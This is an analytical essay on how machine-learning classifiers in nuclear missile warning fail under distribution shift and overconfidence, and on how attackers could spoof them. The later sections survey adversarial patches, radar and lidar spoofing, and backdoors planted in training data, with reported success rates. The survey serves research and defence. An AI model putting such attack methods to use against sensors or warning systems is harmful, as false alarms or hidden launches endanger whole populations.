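The error rates that engineers measure in testing apply only to events like those in the test. Under distribution shift, when the events in use differ from the training data, a classifier may make many more mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on what has changed. The likelihood ratio in a launch rule would then be wrong by an unknown amount.

### What can change

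Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a classifier change but the correct label for any given input does not. Suppose a state trains a classifier on data from high-orbit satellites, then adds low-orbit satellites to the system. The new satellites observe the same missiles from much closer, at a different angle and against a different background, so launches look different in their data than in the training data.

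The base rate can change, as it would in a crisis or a war. In the earlier brightness example, a classifier trained on one missile for every thousand other events gave a reading of 3 a score of about 5%. If a war raises the share of missiles to one event in ten, the same reading is 86% likely to be a missile. The classifier would still score it at 5%, so it would miss real missiles. A classifier trained in wartime and still used after the war would raise false alarms.

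Engineers can correct for a new base rate without retraining by multiplying the odds implied by each score by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, which is about 111 in this example. To do this, they have to know the new rate and assume that missiles and harmless events still look as they did before.

The meaning of a signal can also change while the signal stays the same, which researchers call concept shift. Suppose a state has fired one type of missile hundreds of times with conventional warheads and then fits some missiles of that type with nuclear ones. The plume and trajectory stay the same, but the right response changes. A dangerous signal can also become harmless, as when Dnepr rockets, which were converted Soviet ballistic missiles, carried satellites into orbit between 1999 and 2015. As in the Russian alarm of 1995, only evidence from outside the sensors could reveal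 such a change.

### Why a real attack would differ in several ways at once

An attacker has good reason to use weapons and tactics that the other side has never seen. Armed forces keep some radar and jamming settings, called war reserve modes, out of use in peacetime so that an enemy cannot record them. An attack would also take place during a crisis or a war, when the base rate and the background would already have changed.

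| Feature of the attack | Change in the data | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| New type of missile | Plume is dimmer, brighter or shorter than those on record | Missed attack, or the wrong missile type |
| Manoeuvring glide vehicle | Flight path leaves the usual arc | Wrong estimate of the target, or a lost track |
| Many launches at once | Plumes overlap and tracks cross | Too low a count, or dismissal as a computer fault |
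| Damaged or dazzled sensors | Readings are missing or saturated | Missed attack |
| Heavy background activity | Fires, explosions, aircraft and regional missiles fill the view | False alarm, or a real launch lost among the rest |

A glide vehicle launches on a rocket like any other warhead, so satellites should detect the launch as usual. It then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere, turning along the way. Software that assumes a ballistic arc will predict the wrong target. C4ISRNET describes the Space Force's false track filter as relying on profiles of speed, shape and altitude, and a gliding object might not fit any of the older profiles.

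No huge missile attack has ever taken place, but a simulated one appeared on American screens in November 1979. A classifier trained on that record could learn to treat a very large number of missiles as a sign of a fault, even if every label were correct.

A classifier that uses the lack of a detection as evidence can make errors when sensors are damaged. The seismic classifiers that Cohen and colleagues tested could use the lack of a detection at a station because their data showed which stations were working. If an attacker blinded a satellite with a laser and the warning software still listed the satellite as working, the lack of a detection from that satellite would lower the score of a real attack.

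### Which way the errors go

An unfamiliar event can fall on either side of a classifier's boundary. The two-input classifier from earlier raises an alarm when 4 × brightness + 3 × duration exceeds 12.5, halfway between the averages for noise and missiles. The table compares it with a threshold of 2 on brightness alone, using one familiar event and three new ones.

| Event | Average brightness | Average duration | Chance that the classifier raises an alarm | Chance that the threshold raises an alarm |
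|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile like those on record | 4 | 3 | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| New missile that burns fast | 4 | 0.5 | 84% | 97.7% |
| Dim fire that burns for a long time | 1 | 6 | 97% | 16% |
| Bright, very short flash | 4 | 0 | 76% | 97.7% |

The classifier does better than the threshold on the familiar missile, and somewhat better on the flash, which should not trigger an alarm. But it misses the new missile 16% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the threshold, and it almost always mistakes the fire for a missile. Using duration improved the classifier's results on known events but added a way for unknown events to mislead it, and a network with thousands of inputs can be misled in many more ways.

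Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they lowered the alarm level from 12.5 to 7.5, the classifier would miss only 2.3% of the fast-burning missiles, but ordinary noise would set off an alarm in 6.7% of readings instead of 0.6%.

Training data may make programs that judge whether an enemy is preparing to attack more prone to false alarms. Falcone expects such programs to learn from wargames, because so little data on real nuclear crises exists. He cites an analysis of 26 strategic wargames in which players used nuclear weapons twice, whereas no government used them in any real crisis of the Cold War. A program trained on those games would overestimate the chance of nuclear use.

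Wargames may also leave out surprising attacks. Falcone describes Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise in which a retired general, Paul Van Riper, played the enemy and devastated the American force with unconventional tactics. The organisers restarted the game and scripted most of what followed so that the American side would win. Data from the second version would not include the attack that worked, so a classifier trained on it would be more likely to miss a similar one.

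### Radar images under changed conditions

The best public measurements of distribution shift in military recognition come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. The usual test set is MSTAR, a collection of images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. In the standard test, a program learns from images taken with the radar looking down at 17° and then identifies the vehicles in images taken at 15°. Neural networks now identify about 99% correctly.

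*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder versions of the test, which keep the same training angle but use test images taken at 30° or 45°. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even small changes in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes, and that programs trained under standard conditions often do worse under extended ones.

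In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of each MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and trained a modern network on the narrow frame that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had reported in 2004 and 2005 that recognition programs could exploit the ground around MSTAR vehicles, because the same ground appeared in the training and test images.

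Networks show the same weakness on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger image set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 2.5%.

| What the network saw | Correct on unused images from the training scenes | Correct on new scenes |
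|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The network did better on new scenes without the background, so what it had learned about the background was hurting its performance. The 96.8% is probably slightly too high, since images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical and some may have ended up in both the training and test sets. That could explain only a small part of the drop. A larger program pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better on the new scenes, scoring 16.8%.

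A network trained on archived missile launches could learn a similar shortcut. States test most of their missiles from a few ranges, so the network could learn to associate launches partly with the terrain and position of those ranges. It would then give a lower score to a missile fired from a forest road or an unfamiliar stretch of ocean.

Shaya also varied the radar's angle while holding the amount of training data fixed. Networks scored between 83% and 89% at the angle they had trained on. They averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer. A US Air Force program for recognising missiles also failed when the camera's angle changed.

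The last experiment most closely resembles an attack with a new weapon. Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicles at both a familiar angle and the test angle, 45° away, but on images of the other ten at the familiar angle only. At the test angle, the network correctly identified 9.0% of the images of those ten, compared with 22.4% when it had trained on no vehicles at that angle. It mistook 89.5% of the images for one of the 30 other vehicles. It seems to have learned that any vehicle seen from the test angle must be one of those 30.

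Such an error is a missed attack if the software takes a new missile for a known satellite launcher, and a false alarm if it takes a new satellite launcher for a known missile. Shaya's images all contain a vehicle, so his results don't measure how often a network would report a vehicle in an empty field. A burning rocket stands out far more than a parked truck, so a missile classifier would probably lose less accuracy than these networks did.

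### Project Maven in jungle and snow

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later extended it to satellite images. Its early programs learned mostly from footage of the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in early 2022 the programs could not recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

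Most of these failures are misses, but at least one could cause false alarms. The programs could not tell a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they could report a wreck as a threat. Maven had also produced many false detections before it was used in snow. More than half of its early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

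These figures come from a journalist's interviews, not from a published test. Manson does not say how the military calculated accuracy or how many images it used. Snow, unfamiliar tanks and a new landscape also appeared together, so nobody can say how much of the drop in accuracy the snow caused. The account does show how the failures happened outside a laboratory, with several conditions changing at once and users discovering the problem only after the war had begun.

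Manson said that a drop of ocean spray was enough to interfere with tracking on boats with a single camera. She also said that accuracy at recognising Chinese vessels was still lower than anyone would want, although the military had been collecting images of them since 2023.

### Threshold detectors under new clutter

Threshold detectors also fail under new conditions, as the Soviet satellites probably did in 1983. If sunlit snow raised the average background reading in the brightness example from 0 to 1, a detector with a threshold of 3 would raise false alarms on 2.3% of readings instead of 0.13%, about 17 times as many. But this failure depends on a quantity the sensor measures, so engineers can record how bright snow is and calculate the new false-alarm rate before the detector's first winter.

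Learned classifiers also sometimes lose accuracy as a measurable quantity changes. In Shaya's tests, accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points for every 15° between the test angle and the nearest training angle. A radar operator always knows the angle, so the designers could use this relationship to decide when not to trust the result. But Shaya had to train and test dozens of networks to find it. There was no such relationship for the change of scene, because no single number measures how much a factory yard differs from bare soil.

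This comparison is too favorable to thresholds in one respect, because no brightness threshold could identify 40 types of vehicle under any conditions. Shaya did not test one. A threshold may hold up better in unfamiliar conditions when the task is only to notice something hot and moving. When the system must identify the object, the alternative to a learned classifier is usually a hand-written rule, and the Patriot's rule for anti-radiation missiles failed on a friendly jet that its designers had not allowed for.

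### Retraining when new weapons appear

The main remedy is to collect examples of whatever is new and train the classifier again. This worked for Maven when the Americans directed satellites over Ukraine, photographed the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had the software companies retrain their programs. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes some of this retraining as happening overnight. But Kraus says the Americans began frequently passing likely targets to the Ukrainians in May, about three months after the invasion. Finding the right images, labelling them and earning the users' trust took much longer than the training itself.

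Companies now promise to update classifiers faster. Striveworks (2026), a software firm in Texas, announced that it had kept recognition programs working on several US Navy vessels as conditions at sea changed, and had retrained versions ready within hours. The press release gives no accuracy figures from before or after retraining.

Updating a classifier within hours would be fast enough for a long conventional war, in which an army can lose the first few engagements and learn from them. But a nuclear attack could be over in less than an hour. The classifier would have to recognise a new weapon the first time it was used, so its training examples would have to come from test flights, and states may carry out only a few of these.

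Adding a handful of a new missile's test flights to the archive may help less than expected. The satellites would have recorded the new missile from one or two angles and over one range, while the archive held recordings of older missiles from many angles. Ten vehicles were similarly under-represented in Shaya's experiment, and the network mostly labeled them as familiar ones. If the same happened with missiles, the software would probably still report a launch, but it might identify the new missile as an older one with a different range or purpose.

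Engineers can simulate the weapons they expect. Shaya suggests using computer models of vehicles to fill gaps in a radar library, though he notes that simulated and real images still differ. A weapon that no intelligence agency had thought of would be missing from the simulations. Unless a separate program flagged it as unfamiliar, the classifier would score it like any other event.

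## Classifiers that are confident and wrong

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had learned from data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but 90% confident. Press accounts differ on the type of missile, and neither Defense One nor HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* gives the number of images in the test.

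Project Maven's accuracy has fallen just as far in jungle and snow, but Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence. At 90% confidence, an operator would expect about 10 of every 100 reports to be wrong, but 75 were. The program's confidence implied odds of 9 to 1 that a report was right. The true odds were 1 to 3, so the program overstated them by a factor of 27.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The data explain why the program was so often wrong, but its high confidence was also partly due to the way neural networks are usually trained.

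### Measuring calibration

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a classifier falls short of this. Engineers sort predictions into groups by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This table shows the calculation for 1,000 invented predictions.

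| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 50% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 75% | 200 | 65% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 95% | 700 | 90% | 5 points | 3.5 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 6.0 |

By the same calculation, the Air Force program's error would be 65 points if every report had a confidence of 90%.

A low calibration error can hide a dangerous fault when the important reports are rare. Suppose a classifier examines 100,000 tracks. It labels 99,990 of them "not a missile" with 99.9% confidence, and 99.9% of those labels are correct. It labels the other ten "missile" with 99% confidence, but only five are missiles. The calibration error is about 0.005 percentage points, which looks almost perfect.

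For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group. This measure would not reveal the fault here either, because both kinds of label have a confidence above 95% and would normally fall into the same group. The designers would have to check the "missile" reports separately.

A classifier can be well calibrated and still be useless. If one track in 1,200 is a real missile, a program that gives every track a 1 in 1,200 chance of being one is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish missiles from other tracks.

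### Why networks overstate their confidence

Training encourages classifiers to give extreme scores. Raising the score for a correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from about 0.105 to 0.010, so even after a network classifies every training example correctly, further training can reduce the penalty by pushing scores towards 100%. Confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty, but this doesn't stop the scores from rising, because a large network can fit its training examples so closely that it makes no mistakes on them.

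Guo and colleagues observed this in a network that learned to sort small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its average penalty on them got worse. Designers who choose by accuracy alone would therefore pick the overconfident version. On the same photographs, a small network of an older design had a calibration error of 4.9%, while a much larger and more accurate one had 16.5%.

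The way networks calculate confidence is a further cause. A network produces a raw score for each class, and a formula called softmax converts these into percentages that add up to 100%:

confidence in a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose the classes are ballistic missile, satellite launcher and aircraft, and an object's raw scores are 5, 1 and 0. The confidence in "ballistic missile" is about 98%. An exploding meteor with raw scores of −5, −9 and −10 would get the same confidence, because only the differences between the scores count. The formula has to divide 100% among the known classes even when the object belongs to none of them. In Shaya's experiment with radar images, a vehicle type missing from the training data at the test angle was usually identified, with high confidence, as a different vehicle.

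The two-input classifier from earlier sections does the same. Its score depends on the likelihood ratio between a missile and noise, and

4 × brightness + 3 × duration − 12.5

is the natural logarithm of that ratio. If missiles and noise were equally common in training, a typical missile gets a confidence of 99.9996%. The dim, long-burning fire, with a brightness of 1 and a duration of 6, gets 99.99%. The fire does not look much like a missile. Only about one missile in 8,000 would give a reading that far from the missile average, but only one noise reading in 100 million would be that far from the noise average. The classifier can only compare these two explanations, and it picks the less bad one.

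A fire with double those readings, a brightness of 2 and a duration of 12, is even less like a missile, yet its score is higher than a typical missile's. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network behaves this way in general. These networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has three steps:

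1. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.
2. If an input moves away from zero in a straight line, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From then on, for almost every direction, the gap between the highest raw score and the others keeps growing with distance, so the confidence approaches 100%.

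The proof covers inputs that can grow without limit, but real sensors have a maximum reading. Even so, when Hein and colleagues raised the contrast of random noise images and clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, a network trained on ten classes of photograph classified 99.9% of the images with more than 95% confidence.

They also tried training with an added penalty for being confident about noise. The table shows the average confidence of the two versions. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

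| Images | Ordinary training | Training with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs from the ten classes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs from other classes | 76% | 76% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Random noise | 83% | 10% |

The added penalty nearly eliminated overconfidence about noise without making the network less accurate, but it did not reduce overconfidence about photographs from other classes. A new type of missile would probably look more like the old missiles than like random noise, so this kind of training might not prevent overconfidence about it.

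### Temperature scaling and ensembles

The simplest fix is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying the softmax formula. With a temperature of 2, the raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 98% to 82%. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest average penalty on labelled examples kept out of training. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the large network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

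That result assumes that the network will receive the same kind of data that the engineers used to choose the temperature. A temperature of 2 would only reduce the classifier's confidence in the dim fire from 99.99% to 99.1%, and its confidence in the fire with doubled readings would still be above 99.9999%.

Another fix is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights, and average their percentages. Because of underspecification, the networks may disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the average confidence. But networks that have all learned from one missile at one angle may make the same mistake.

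### Calibration on unfamiliar data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested both repairs on data that differed from the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and measured the calibration error for each of the 80 combinations. The table gives the median error and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the combinations exceeded.

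| Method | Ten classes: median | Ten classes: upper quartile | 1,000 classes: median | 1,000 classes: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped with distorted photographs, but much less than with familiar ones. On data about clicks on online ads, it raised the median error from 9.7% to 11.3%. Ensembles did best on most measures, though every method got worse as the distortion increased. The researchers concluded that better calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to changed data.

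Research on satellite images, which are closer to missile warning, largely confirms this. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image-processing networks on images with simulated clouds. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under full cover. Calibration error rose from about 4% on clear images to between 32% and 82% under full cover, almost always because the networks were overconfident. Motion blur did much less harm.

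Under medium cloud, temperature scaling left the average error of networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images almost unchanged, at 40.3% compared with 40.0%. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs had a lower error, about 24%, so specialised pretraining did not help. How the networks ranked by calibration on clear images barely predicted how they ranked under cloud. A government that chose between warning programs by their calibration on routine data could easily pick the wrong one.

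Ensembles helped only partly, and for one network they made calibration worse under full cloud cover. This may be partly because Lehmann and colleagues trained only the final layer of each network, so the members of an ensemble shared all their other layers. Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, had trained ten separate networks. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. The clouds were artificial, and the results might differ for fully retrained networks.

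Other recent research qualifies these findings:

- *Size and data.* *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which larger models with more pretraining data tended to be better calibrated on changed data. Ovadia and colleagues saw no such gain from making networks larger with the same data. If the extra data are what help, missile warning will benefit less, because recordings of attacks are so scarce.
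- *Better scaling.* *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a temperature that depends on how a prediction's confidence ranks among the others, and reports that it holds up under severe shift. The method relies on that ranking staying roughly the same. Under Lehmann and colleagues' heavy clouds, high confidence was no longer a reliable sign of a correct answer, so correcting the percentages might not have helped much.
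- *Underconfidence.* According to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), networks that process graphs, which are sets of linked items, are often underconfident on familiar data. In a warning system, too little confidence would cause missed attacks.

A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), concludes that significant miscalibration remains in modern networks, usually in the form of overconfidence.

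### Older systems were overconfident too

Automated warning systems could be confident and wrong before machine learning. The Soviet officer Petrov later recalled that his system had rated the reliability of its 1983 false alarm as "highest". A fixed rule that classifies an aircraft as a missile may give no probability, so its users have to guess how far to trust it.

Engineers can count how often a fixed rule's alarms were right, but this gives the same figure for every alarm. A classifier's scores let them separate strong alarms from weak ones and correct percentages that turn out to be wrong. Lehmann and colleagues used only 400 labelled images to choose each temperature, while a missile warning centre discards thousands of false tracks a month. For routine events, a learned classifier's confidence could therefore be much better founded than that of any earlier warning system.

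Engineers can make this correction only once they have labelled examples of the new conditions, and as with retraining, a nuclear attack would leave no time for that. After the Air Force test, they could have adjusted the program to report a confidence of about 25% for overhead images. It would still have been wrong three times out of four, but operators would have known to ignore it.

### Uses of a confidence score

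On familiar events, operators can safely use a classifier's confidence scores to rank tracks and look at the most likely missiles first. Designers can also use the scores to set an alarm threshold, as long as they measure the error rate at that threshold on past events instead of inferring it from the scores.

An automated system should not treat a classifier's score as the probability of an attack. Under the rule derived earlier, a machine might launch when this probability exceeded 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. If a classifier overstated the odds by a factor of 27, as the Air Force program did, the true odds would be about 3.7 to 1, and more than a fifth of the machine's launches would be mistakes. DIU's request for confidence-scored alerts that automated workflows can use does not mention calibration.

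Raising the score threshold would not solve the problem. In the two-input example, the fire with doubled readings scores higher than a typical missile, so a threshold high enough to exclude the fire would also exclude nearly all real missiles.

The designers could instead make each alert show how many past alerts had a similar score and how many of those were right. Operators would then see how much evidence the percentage was based on. For routine launches there could be hundreds of past cases, but for a nuclear attack there would be none.

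## False alarms caused on purpose

If a classifier mistakes long-burning fires for missiles, someone who knows this could light one to cause a false alarm. This is an example of spoofing, which means deliberately causing a sensor or classifier to report something that is not there. Falcone and colleagues also use the word for hiding real missiles, which leads to missed attacks rather than false alarms. They expect a rival nuclear power to be more interested in hiding its missiles, and a weaker state or a terrorist group to be more interested in faking someone else's.

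### Four routes to a false alarm

| Route | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must reach | Is a threshold detector as exposed as a learned classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data in the network | What normal messages and displays look like | Computers or links behind the sensors, or a supplier | Yes |
| Decoys and imitated signals | How the sensor works and how a launch appears to it | The sensor's field of view | Yes, often more so |
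| Inputs crafted against the classifier | Its learned boundary, or that of a similar model | The scene in front of the sensor, or its data | Much less |
| Corrupted training data | How engineers collect and label examples | The archive, the labelling or a supplier | No, though someone could change the threshold |

The accidental false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 show what false data in the network can do. The sensors worked correctly, and the false missile data entered the system downstream of them. An attacker who could write to the same computers would not have to fool any detector, so it hardly matters whether the detector uses a threshold or a learned rule. A learned classifier does add another target for tampering, the file that holds its weights. Nobody could spot a few changed weights among millions by eye, whereas an engineer can check a threshold by reading one number.

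These computers are hard to reach. An article on AI and nuclear weapons on QOSHE, a site that republishes commentary, reports that much of America's nuclear command is still low-tech, partly because its designers want to keep vital systems physically separate from larger networks. Separation does not protect against components that arrive with malicious code already in them, and Falcone and colleagues count such components among the main cyber risks. Tamburrini (2023) adds in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* that modernisation gives attackers more software to attack.

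Decoys and imitated signals act on the sensor itself. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 was an accidental decoy that raised an alarm because it resembled a Trident missile on radar, not because of any learned rule. Researchers have deliberately made the small radars in cars detect objects that weren't there. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports injecting several virtual moving objects into radars of a type already on the road, using only radio signals. *Who is in Control?* (2020) describes an attacker who needs to know the radar's signal but not the software that interprets it. MadRadar, a later system, could estimate the settings of an unknown radar in real time, according to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025).

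Missile warning radars are much harder to deceive. The attacker would have to transmit from somewhere the radar is looking, and the false missile would have to follow a believable path for minutes.

A learned classifier can make crude fakes less effective. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) describes how researchers tried to fool a car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Ordinary spoofing failed because the car used a learned detector, so they had to compute a signal tailored to that detector. But *MirrorGuard* (2026) points out that an attacker can create a phantom obstacle with a well-placed mirror, without knowing anything about the detector. The phantom appears in the raw lidar measurements, so it reaches any program that uses them.

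### Inputs crafted against a learned boundary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Tamburrini mentions image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and a model turtle for a rifle. He thinks a classifier for nuclear early warning could make similar errors.

Tiny changes to an image can be enough to cause a false alarm. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 numbers, such as the pixels of an infrared image. Each fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1, and a missile shifts the average of each by only 0.05, upwards in some and downwards in others. By adding up these shifts with the right signs, the classifier separates missiles from noise by five standard deviations, the same as the earlier classifier that combined brightness and duration. To bring an average noise image to the alarm level, an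 attacker has to move every number by 0.025 in the direction a missile would. Nobody looking at the image would notice a change that small, which is one-fortieth of the normal fluctuation.

But the attacker has to know the 10,000 directions. Random guesses would typically move the score only about 1% of the way to the alarm level.

A brightness threshold has no such hidden weakness, because an attacker can cross it only by producing a bright enough spot, which an officer who checks the reading will see. But the attacker needs no special knowledge, because more brightness always works.

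Few attackers could control thousands of pixels in a satellite's image. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) argues that an outsider can hardly break into an imaging radar system and rewrite the image, so the attacker has to place reflecting objects on the ground and accept the changes they produce. A missile launch appears to a warning satellite as little more than a bright spot, so an attacker has even less room to add a subtle pattern.

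### Corrupted training data

An attacker who can alter the training examples can create a weakness in the classifier instead of having to find one. The most worrying version is a backdoor, which the attacker creates by adding examples that contain an unusual mark, the trigger, and a false label. The classifier then behaves normally until the trigger appears. *ODPure* (2026) describes backdoored object detectors that either miss a real object or report a "ghost" in an empty part of the picture. Ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor, because the test examples would not contain the trigger.

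To plant a false alarm this way, the attacker would need access to the archive, to the people who label it, or to a company that supplies a partly trained model. Training the classifier on simulated attacks makes this easier in one respect, because somebody else may have written the simulation software.

A foreign state could also influence the archive without breaking into anything, since it launches many of the missiles recorded there. But staff would normally label these events correctly as tests or satellite launches. A state could use this to make its launches look routine, which would make a missed attack more likely, rather than a false alarm.

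### What researchers have achieved against infrared and radar classifiers

Most published attacks hide something from the detector. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed a patch that hides a person from infrared cameras by making parts of the body look colder. They optimised it against one detection program whose inner workings they knew, and it succeeded in 81% of cases on test images. Against six other programs, it succeeded in 24% to 86% of cases.

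Chen and colleagues then tested patches on real people. A version made of foil and insulating tape worked 94% of the time indoors, 82% among vegetation and 53% in a city. They also built a panel that switches between patterns electrically. With the right pattern for each setting, it worked 82% of the time in open country and 56% in the city, both well below the 91.55% in the paper's abstract. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a higher rate, 92.59% in physical tests, for a cold patch that needs no adapting to each person or pose.

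Attacks that work on a computer often fail in the physical world. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes patches for ordinary cameras that cut one detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 when researchers inserted them into the images. When they printed the patches and placed them in front of the camera, the confidence was 0.88.

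In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a program that recognizes vehicles in radar images. They placed four simulated metal reflectors on and around a military vehicle from the MSTAR image set. When they used the program itself to calculate the reflectors' positions, it misidentified the vehicle in 69.1% of images. With randomly placed reflectors the rate was 7.4%, so most of the effect came from knowing the classifier. Reflectors designed against one network fooled a different one even more often, at 76.9%, while another network resisted every attack better than the rest. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on an imaging radar.

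Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, unusually count both kinds of error. They again knew the detection program, and they tested the attack only on a computer, by dimming parts of radar images that contained ships. The share of ships that the program missed rose from 4% to 41%. False alarms rose from 0.043 per image, or about one in every 23 images, to 1.021 per image. The attack also worked on five programs not used to design it, though all five belong to the same family as the original.

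This comes closest to evidence that an attacker could cause false alarms, but it doesn't show that anyone could make a ship appear on an empty sea, because the patches were placed on top of real ships. Dimming an image also seems an odd way to imitate a rocket engine.

| Target | Effect | Setting | Attacker knew the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared person detector | Hides people | Physical, switchable panel | Yes | 82% in open country, 56% in a city |
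| Six other infrared person detectors | Hides people | Digital | No | 24% to 86% |
| Radar recognition of vehicles | Mislabels real vehicles | Simulated | Yes | 69.1% |
| Radar detection of ships | Hides ships and adds false ones | Digital | Yes | Misses rose from 4% to 41%, false alarms from 0.043 to 1.021 per image |
| Car radars | Creates moving objects | Physical | Not needed | Demonstrated on real radars |

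An attacker who wants a false alarm needs a targeted attack, which makes the classifier give a specific wrong answer. Making it mistake a fire for a satellite launch, for example, would not be enough. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports targeted attacks that work in the physical world, so the difficulty is not fundamental. However, those attacks were on traffic sign recognition, and an attacker can get close to a traffic sign.

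An attacker also has to make the false detection last. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that fooling a detector in one frame may achieve little against a system that tracks objects over time and uses several kinds of sensor. But they also review attacks on the tracking software itself, which can produce false tracks that persist. A missile warning system also builds tracks from many readings, so a single misread image would probably become one more false track for an operator to discard.

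Adding a second kind of sensor helps against attacks designed for the first. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) found that patterns meant to fool an ordinary camera did little damage to detectors that also used infrared. Attacks that made the two images disagree about an object's position did far more damage. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch that deceived combined visible and infrared detectors on real cars without knowledge of the models, though only within a limited range of distances and angles. In both papers the attack hid an object or degraded its detection. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that adding false radar points to systems that combine a camera with radar harmed distance estimates more than object detection, which stayed stable.

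For now, attackers have a better chance of using a classifier's weaknesses to hide a missile than to fake one. Putting false data into the network would probably be a more practical way to fake a large attack.

### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party deliberately sets off a war between two other states. During the Cold War, people feared that a small or new nuclear power would provoke a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, explains that the name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it. The third party would likewise hope to start the war and come out of it unchanged.

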